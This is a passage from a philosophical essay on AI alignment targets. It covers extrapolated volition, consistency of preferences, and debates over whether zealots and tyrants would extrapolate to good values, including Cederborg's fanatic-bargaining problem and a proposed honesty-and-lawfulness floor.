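She could still lose out by giving up the nursing job with the bonus for the violin, then giving up the violin for the nursing job without the bonus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up £500 worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a simple rule that prevents this, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up the nursing job with the bonus, she would refuse the same job without it. She can follow this rule without deciding whether she prefers nursing or music.

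In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Thornley among several recent critics of the theory. They note that AI alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. In their view, doing so is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a rational agent, and designers could instead build AI tools whose preferences are only locally coherent, without a single utility function behind them. The paper is a broad review, and they say their arguments are brief and not meant to be decisive. But the woman's case supports them on one point, since she can avoid exploitation without complete preferences.

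More importantly for Tomas, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. A zealot can satisfy all its conditions, and then no series of trades he would accept can leave him with a sure loss. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. Such standards might well protect heretics, but they would do so by limiting what an AI may do for Tomas, whether or not his wants were consistent.

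### Whether people can reason with preferences

Perhaps Tomas agrees that his preferences about the will shouldn't be circular. In *Reasoning with Preferences?* (2006), John Broome asked whether someone in this position could correct his preferences by reasoning.

Reasoning with beliefs is easy to understand. Tomas can say to himself, "The temple closes on Fridays. Today is Friday. So the temple is closed," and he ends up with a new belief. But if he says, "Rationality requires me not to have these three preferences together," he only gains a belief about his preferences, and the preferences may not change. If he says, "Leaving the money to my daughter would be better," he expresses a belief about what is better. It isn't obvious what he could say to himself that would express the preference itself and lead him to a new one.

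Supporters of extrapolation describe it as following a person's own thinking further than the person can. But if nobody can reason with preferences, an AI that removes one of Tomas's preferences is changing him in some other way, as a pill might, rather than finishing his reasoning for him. That isn't necessarily wrong, since people also change through friendship, grief and travel, but describing the change as Tomas having "thought faster" doesn't justify it.

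### Carlsmith's case for self-examination

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith (2023) gives his own reasons for examining one's values even if there are no objective moral truths, one of which is to find out what is possible. Someone might approve of adding the lizards on Monday, approve of making everyone equal on Tuesday, say on Wednesday that the utopia is better than the lizards, and say on Thursday that they would never have circular preferences. Each answer sounds good, but nobody can hold all four at once. When Carlsmith stopped hoping to keep everything, none of the principles seemed obvious to him any more, and he felt freer.

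Self-examination can also show people what they are actually doing. In Carlsmith's example, a man writes that all men are created equal while he owns slaves. Consistency alone doesn't require him to free them, since he could give up the principle instead, but noticing the inconsistency shows him that his view of himself was false.

The hardest part of resolving an inconsistency is choosing what kind of person to be. For example, a man at dinner is horrified to hear about a dog in a cramped cage, then realises that the pig on his plate lived in much the same way, yet he feels nothing for the pig. He wonders if he only cares about animals with soft fur, but the thought of a caged hippo upsets him too. The best explanation is that he cares about whichever animals his culture favours.

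He could accept this and carry on eating. Or he could pay closer attention to what is happening to the dog and the pig, which Carlsmith calls "looking again". He might decide that he cares about their suffering. Even if his feelings about pigs never change, he can put down the pork chop because the pig suffered, and Carlsmith thinks it would then be true that he cares about pigs.

Tomas could also learn that if he had grown up next door, he would probably want everyone to eat pork at midwinter. This might not trouble him, because he already knows that his parents taught him to obey. But he may never have sat with a heretic in a prison cell and paid attention to what was happening there.

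On this account, inconsistencies are worth finding because they give a person something to decide. An AI that removed Tomas's want would make that decision for him. Carlsmith even says that people aren't bound by what they would do or feel in more idealised circumstances. If he is right, the problem extends to extrapolation in general, which relies on those circumstances to determine what people want. But he also accepts that self-examination is only one good thing among others and competes for time with things like jogging, so his account leaves people to decide how much it is worth.

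### Steps a person endorses

In an online exchange about CEV, a critic asked where consistency could get a special status. Most people would agree that their moral views should be consistent. Most would also say that torturing their families would be wrong, and they probably wouldn't call that less important than consistency. If consistency gets its authority from people's intuitions, it has no more authority than their opposition to torture. Supporters could reply that people would value consistency more if they thought about it longer, but this is circular, because it assumes that longer thought already has special authority.

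The critic also had a more general objection to idealising people. Anyone who gives people moral knowledge as part of the changes has already assumed the answer, but if the changes include only facts and better reasoning, it is still an open question whether the result would be good.

A defender answered that extrapolation needn't put consistency above everything else. He suggested listing all the changes someone could make to their own mind and starting with those that seem safe from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep. The person would then work down the list cautiously, taking only the steps they endorsed. They could also keep a copy of their earlier self, consult it later, and give it a veto. The defender expected that even this cautious process would take people very far from where they started. He also thought it was wise to reject clever arguments for horrifying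 conclusions.

This gives Tomas a much better answer than Vera did, because he would lose a want only through steps he had agreed to. The critic was happy with it as a practical plan that many people could support, but denied that the outcome would have any special claim to be right. The critic also thought the outcome would probably depend on arbitrary details of the procedure, but saw no obviously better option.

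The veto also has problems. Tomas might endorse more sleep, then a course in the history of his religion, then a year living among heretics, and come back wanting to leave them alone. The copy of his earlier self has done none of this and might be appalled by the change. If the copy went through the same experiences first, it might well agree, but it would no longer represent the earlier Tomas. Somebody also has to decide which steps to offer him and in what order.

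Tomas might also endorse the sleep and refuse everything else. He would then still want the authorities to punish heretics, and the heretics have no veto under this procedure.

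## Whether cruel and zealous people would extrapolate well

Tomas is a made-up character, so we can stipulate that he is as stubborn as we like. Real zealots and tyrants might lose their cruel wants once they knew more and felt safe, in which case the consistency test would rarely be needed. LessWrong users argued about this in spring 2026, mostly using Vladimir Putin as the example.

### The case for Putin

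Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, imagines a Putin who has everything he wants, no longer has to defend his rule, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka expects this Putin, like the vast majority of people, would want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. He thinks even bad people share enough human tastes and affections for the result to be worth having, though unlike Michael Smith, he doesn't think all minds would come to want the same things.

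In the post, Habryka compares Putin's extrapolated wants with an empty universe or one that follows inhuman values, though he says he would still prefer his own to Putin's. He is arguing against people who want the United States to race ahead with AI because slowing down might let Xi Jinping's values shape the future.

Habryka mainly argues that the pressures of office explain much of what looks like cruelty. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would personally like. A Putin who could never lose power would have no reason to fake an election. Habryka also thinks that the climb to the top selects mainly for competence, and that people everywhere exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are.

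If he is right, much of a tyrant's cruelty is a derived want, and it would disappear along with the threat to his rule. The historical evidence is mixed. In the comments on Habryka's post, Kaj Sotala pointed out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal once nobody could restrain them. Someone else in the wider discussion looked at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure and estimated, without a formal count, that about half had ruled well. But even the safest king had more to fear than Putin does in the thought experiment.

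A means can also turn into an end, as Tomas's obedience did. One commenter argued that people who have had to be ruthless for decades may come to value ruthlessness and defend it. Habryka replied that reflection would tend to undo such changes, because people get bored and try not to let accidents of their history decide what they value. This may hold for habits people find tiresome, but it is less convincing for habits they are proud of.

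### Hell without God

Habryka also expects people to give up false beliefs, because he thinks almost nobody with an intact mind would, on reflection, choose to be wrong about something important. In his view, someone who knew everything about the world would need an extraordinary commitment to keep believing in hell. He doubts that people in power often have such a commitment, because their jobs are too competitive for anyone whose thinking is badly broken.

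Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that a zealot might want people in hell because hell is part of how she pictures a just world, rather than because God wants them there. If a woman who grew up imagining sinners burning learns that there is no God and no hell, she may conclude that sinners are going unpunished. A different commenter added that if a superintelligence carries out her wants, she has more or less become a god and could build the hell herself.

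The point is sound, since a final want can persist without the belief that produced it, but it doesn't show how many believers have such a want. The research on religious residue suggests that some habits outlast faith, but it concerns habits like volunteering. Habryka suggested a simple survey of whether people would want to keep believing false things, and said that his case would be much harder to make if they did. Nobody in the discussion ran one. Even a good survey would record only people's predictions about themselves, and few believers have much idea what they would want after losing their faith.

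Zealous people could also do great damage without being cruel. Another LessWrong writer, replying in May 2026, imagined someone who thinks that death gives life its meaning and therefore makes everyone mortal again. Someone else might believe that life is suffering and end it for everybody out of kindness. Both would apply their principles to themselves too, so it isn't obvious that a consistency test would stop them.

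### Locking in a faith

These arguments assume that people would let themselves change. In the discussion of the May reply, one participant thought it would be strange to lock in one's present values. Another could easily imagine believers doing it to make sure they never became apostates.

Suppose an AI truthfully tells Tomas that after a year among heretics he would want to leave them alone. From his point of view, it would be quite sensible to take this as a warning and ask the AI to make sure it never happens. The 2004 version of CEV gives him some support, since it counts only the desires a person would want it to count, and Tomas doesn't want it to count the desires he would have as an apostate.

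The May reply argued that the result might depend on whether a person first gains knowledge or control over their own mind. A Hitler who first learned enough economics and psychology might discover that the Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, and drop his antisemitism. If he could edit his own mind before he learned any of this, he might fix his hatred in place so that no later discovery could change it.

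A critic answered that this second Hitler would be making a mistake by his own standards. If he hates Jews only because he thinks they cause harm, he gains nothing by continuing to hate them after learning that they don't. This is a good answer for derived wants, but it doesn't help with someone who hates for the sake of hating, because he has good reason to protect his hatred.

Another participant said that CEV should consider every order and treat the differences as spread, Yudkowsky's term for unpredictability. The AI would then give Hitler's views on the subject less weight, though this wouldn't determine which extrapolated version of him to believe.

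The person who expected believers to use lock-in also wanted a milder form to protect themselves, such as a return to their present mind if the future filled up with torture chambers. They saw two dangers that call for trials of different lengths. A single bad change shows its effects quickly, so short trials with frequent checks would catch it. Thousands of small, reasonable-looking changes might add up to something monstrous, and only a long trial would reveal that. A believer could use either kind of trial to catch the first signs of doubt.

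Perhaps most people would never start reflecting, and so wouldn't bother to lock anything in. Commenting on Habryka's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought that even with an obedient superintelligence, Putin would probably not change his mind about anything crucial, since people don't like doing so. Habryka found this hard to imagine over centuries, because Putin values intelligence and information and would surely want more of both. Someone else observed that a ruler can become much cleverer without examining his values. Habryka agreed that if Putin gained total power, the result would usually be much stupider than Putin's extrapolated volition, and Habryka's argument covers only the worlds in which the extrapolation happens.

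### People who enjoy power

Ruthenis's other objection concerned people who enjoy dominating others. Being feared can be a different pleasure from being admired, and someone who wants to be feared needs victims. The victims' suffering would be part of what that person wants, so neither safety nor better information would remove the reason for it.

One commenter hoped to satisfy people who want to dominate others by giving them the feeling of power without any victims. The commenter thought people would lose some desires, such as the desire to watch films, if acting on them stopped feeling good, but would keep others, such as a parent's desire to look after a child. The commenter expected the desire to dominate to be one that people would lose, but would not bet the fate of the world on that.

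Habryka rejected this argument, although it would have helped him. Almost any want can be redescribed as a want for the satisfaction of fulfilling it, and then nobody would want anything except pleasant feelings. The distinction between wanting something and wanting the satisfaction of getting it still seems useful. Some bullies would accept a perfect imitation of a frightened victim, knowing that nobody was there, while others would feel cheated, and an AI could find out how a particular bully would react.

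How much harm these people would do depends partly on how much cruelty they want. Habryka argued that a man who hates Bob might torture him, which would be horrible, but would have no obvious reason to create a trillion copies of Bob and torture those too, so the rest of the universe could flourish. Sotala thought this made hatred sound too much like a considered opinion. Someone with an obsessive hatred might hurt Bob as much as possible, find that it brings no relief, and start making copies because nothing else is left to do. Habryka answered that this looks like a compulsion, which most people would be glad to lose. Sotala agreed that some would, but thought others would refuse because they would notice that giving up the hatred meant less pain for Bob.

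Ruthenis also described a selfish ruler who doesn't torture people on a large scale, but saves almost all the universe's resources to prolong his own life. He keeps a small court whose members live or die as he pleases. There would then be about as much terror as happiness. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, so the universe would eventually fill with people.

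Ruthenis would still prefer human extinction to Putin controlling such an AI. Another commenter would prefer no future at all to a paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible. People who weigh suffering like this could accept all of Habryka's claims about psychology and still reject his conclusion.

### How common lasting cruelty is

The participants put numbers on some of these claims. Every figure in the table is a guess, with no survey or experiment behind it.

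| Claim | Guess | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Putin's extrapolated wants would not include terrorising people on a vast scale | Over 90% likely | Habryka |
| Putin has a lasting wish to torture people for its own sake | About 3% likely | Habryka |
| People who would still value others' suffering when completely secure | 5% to 50% of people | The writer of the May reply |
| People with more sadism than empathy once all pressure is gone | About 1% of people | A commenter on the May reply |
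| A person who gains supreme power having more sadism than empathy | About 10% likely | The same commenter |
| People who would want large-scale suffering after reflection | Under 5% of people | Another commenter on the May reply |

The guesses are about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The commenter who gave the last figure found it barely plausible that 5% or more of people would take permanent revenge on particular enemies. That desire is limited by how many enemies a person has, while a desire for every unbeliever to burn grows with the number of unbelievers. The commenter thought very few people would keep the second desire once they knew the truth about their religion.

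They also disagreed about whether cruel people are more likely to reach the top. The May reply said they are, because anyone who climbs to power keeps having to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity. A critic compared this to baseball. Players have to run, but people who love running don't necessarily make the best players, because they may neglect their batting. Likewise, someone who enjoys hurting people may hurt the wrong ones and make enemies. But the critic accepted that sadists might seek powerful jobs because of what those jobs let them do.

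So the dispute leaves it very uncertain how often cruelty would last. If one person's wants guide the AI, a small chance of cruelty may be tolerable. The May reply suggested that extrapolating a whole group would be safer still, since the good members would want good things for everyone and the selfish ones might not care as long as the AI left them alone. That argument assumes the bad members are indifferent to other people, so it doesn't apply to fanatics.

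### How a few fanatics could win

Thomas Cederborg's objection to one version of CEV, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023, shows how much a few fanatics could matter. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a proposal in which a delegate for each person's extrapolated volition sits in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain and then vote on what kind of AI to build. They must act as if a lottery will decide the vote, with an option that gets 1% of the votes having a 1% chance of winning, but no lottery is actually held. The rule is meant to stop a solid majority, however narrow, from doing whatever it likes to everyone else.

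Cederborg assumes that the delegates represent people perfectly. A tiny number of them represent fanatics who sincerely want all heretics to suffer as much as possible. The fanatics would settle for a high probability of a lesser punishment instead of a low probability of the maximum one.

Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are fanatics. The other 990 rate a good future at 1, the lesser punishment at −10 and the maximum punishment at −10,000. If every delegate votes for their first choice, the 990 expect

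0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −99.01

If everyone votes for the lesser punishment, the 99% of the town who aren't fanatics get −10 for certain, so they agree to it. The fanatics also agree, provided they prefer the certainty of the lesser punishment to a 1% chance of the maximum one. The vote is then unanimous, including the 99% who are voting for their own punishment.

Nobody is bluffing, and the fanatics gain power because what they want is so cruel. If the maximum punishment were ten times as bad, the 990 would accept anything better than about −999. In Cederborg's version, the lesser punishment is much worse than anything a town could inflict. For each heretic, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds that the heretic cares about intensely and torments them for 10¹⁵ years of experienced time. The heretics still agree to this because the AI could devise something worse.

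This makes the rarity of fanatics much less reassuring. Even one in a million would be enough if the punishment they wanted were bad enough. A commenter replied that probably nobody would be a fanatic after extrapolation, which takes the argument back to Putin and the believers in hell. The commenter also replied that an AI might design minds capable of as much happiness as suffering. In the town's case, a future worth 10,000 would make the lottery worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 9,800 to the majority, so they would refuse the deal. But this assumes that they value extra happiness as highly as they fear extra pain, and many people don't.

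### CEV's own safeguards

The 2004 version of CEV has no such parliament, and a wish to torment 99% of humanity should fail its requirement of strong agreement. If the wish passed anyway, the Last Judge could still stop it.

These safeguards would probably defeat the fanatics in the example. They are weaker against cruelty that many people share or don't much mind. CEV gives more weight to wants that are strong and clear, and a zealot's wants are often both, while his neighbours may have only a weak, muddled dislike of persecution. The Last Judge might also fail, and checking the outcome doesn't show anyone what to aim at.

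Cederborg proposed a different safeguard. The AI should ignore other people's preferences about any given person, whom he calls Steve, unless those preferences express concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking them into account. In the town, the AI would ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the fanatics would have nothing to bargain with.

In Tomas's case, the rule achieves what supporters of the consistency test wanted, regardless of why he wants heretics punished. He can keep that desire, but it has no influence on what the AI does to heretics. His daughter would presumably still benefit from his love for her, because that love is concern for her well-being.

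The exceptions are difficult to define. Tomas might say that prison is good for a heretic's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would deal with the example, and nobody could sensibly describe maximum suffering as concern. Compulsory religious schooling is harder to classify. Read literally, the rule also ignores a widow's wish to see her husband's murderer in prison, unless the murderer approves. Someone would have to decide which punishments are acceptable, and people with different ideas of justice would decide differently.

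Cederborg believes the parliament is one case of a general problem. If an AI does what a group of billions wants, no single member has much say over which preferences about them the AI adopts. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) extends the criticism to AIs that put everyone's preferences on a common scale and add them up, for several ways of setting the scale. One of his critics replied that nobody should aim a powerful AI at a fixed formula, and that a sensible process would keep improving its description of the goal. That may well be right, but the process would still need some way to recognise an improvement.

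### A floor of honesty, accuracy and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a target that needs neither extrapolation nor the consistency test. In their proposal, an AI should aim to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They call these requirements a floor, above which the AI can adapt to local customs and to real disagreements about values, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

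The AI gives the most competent answer that is accurate, honest and lawful, and refuses if there is none. It therefore can't justify a lie by its good results. A doctor who exaggerates their confidence might persuade more patients to finish their treatment, but the AI may not exaggerate. It may write a persuasive sales pitch, but may not make up a satisfied customer.

This has clear advantages for Tomas and his neighbours. If a forger wrote the verse about heretics, the AI will say so. It will also refuse to fabricate evidence against a heretic, whether Tomas obeys his book out of duty or love. Nobody has to find his real reasons or decide how to correct his wants, and a few fanatics can't bargain the floor away, because it doesn't come from adding up what people want. Kazeev and Phan also argue that developers can check the floor today, for example by scoring an AI's forecasts or comparing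 the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities. Nobody can check an extrapolated volition in these ways.

The floor would also override CEV in some cases. If a better-informed humanity wanted an AI to tell people comforting lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell those lies, but Kazeev and Phan would still forbid it.

They concede that any defence of the floor belongs to a particular tradition. They reply that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whereas a rule about gender roles depends only on what people happen to prefer. They add that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any set of goals. This is plausible, but it includes the goals of persecutors, such as an inquisitor who needs accurate records and honest informers.

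The floor works best against wants that depend on mistaken beliefs. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An accurate AI can tell them that it isn't necessary and often does harm. A harder case they mention is majority support in several Muslim-majority countries for religious penalties that include death for leaving the faith.

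Kazeev and Phan measure lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, whatever the rules are. A law that punishes every heretic in the same way, after a fair hearing, could meet that standard, and officials could enforce it without lying. They don't claim that every law is just, and they say that safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain. Those limits might well protect the heretics, but they would have to rest on a judgement about harm, which the floor doesn't supply.
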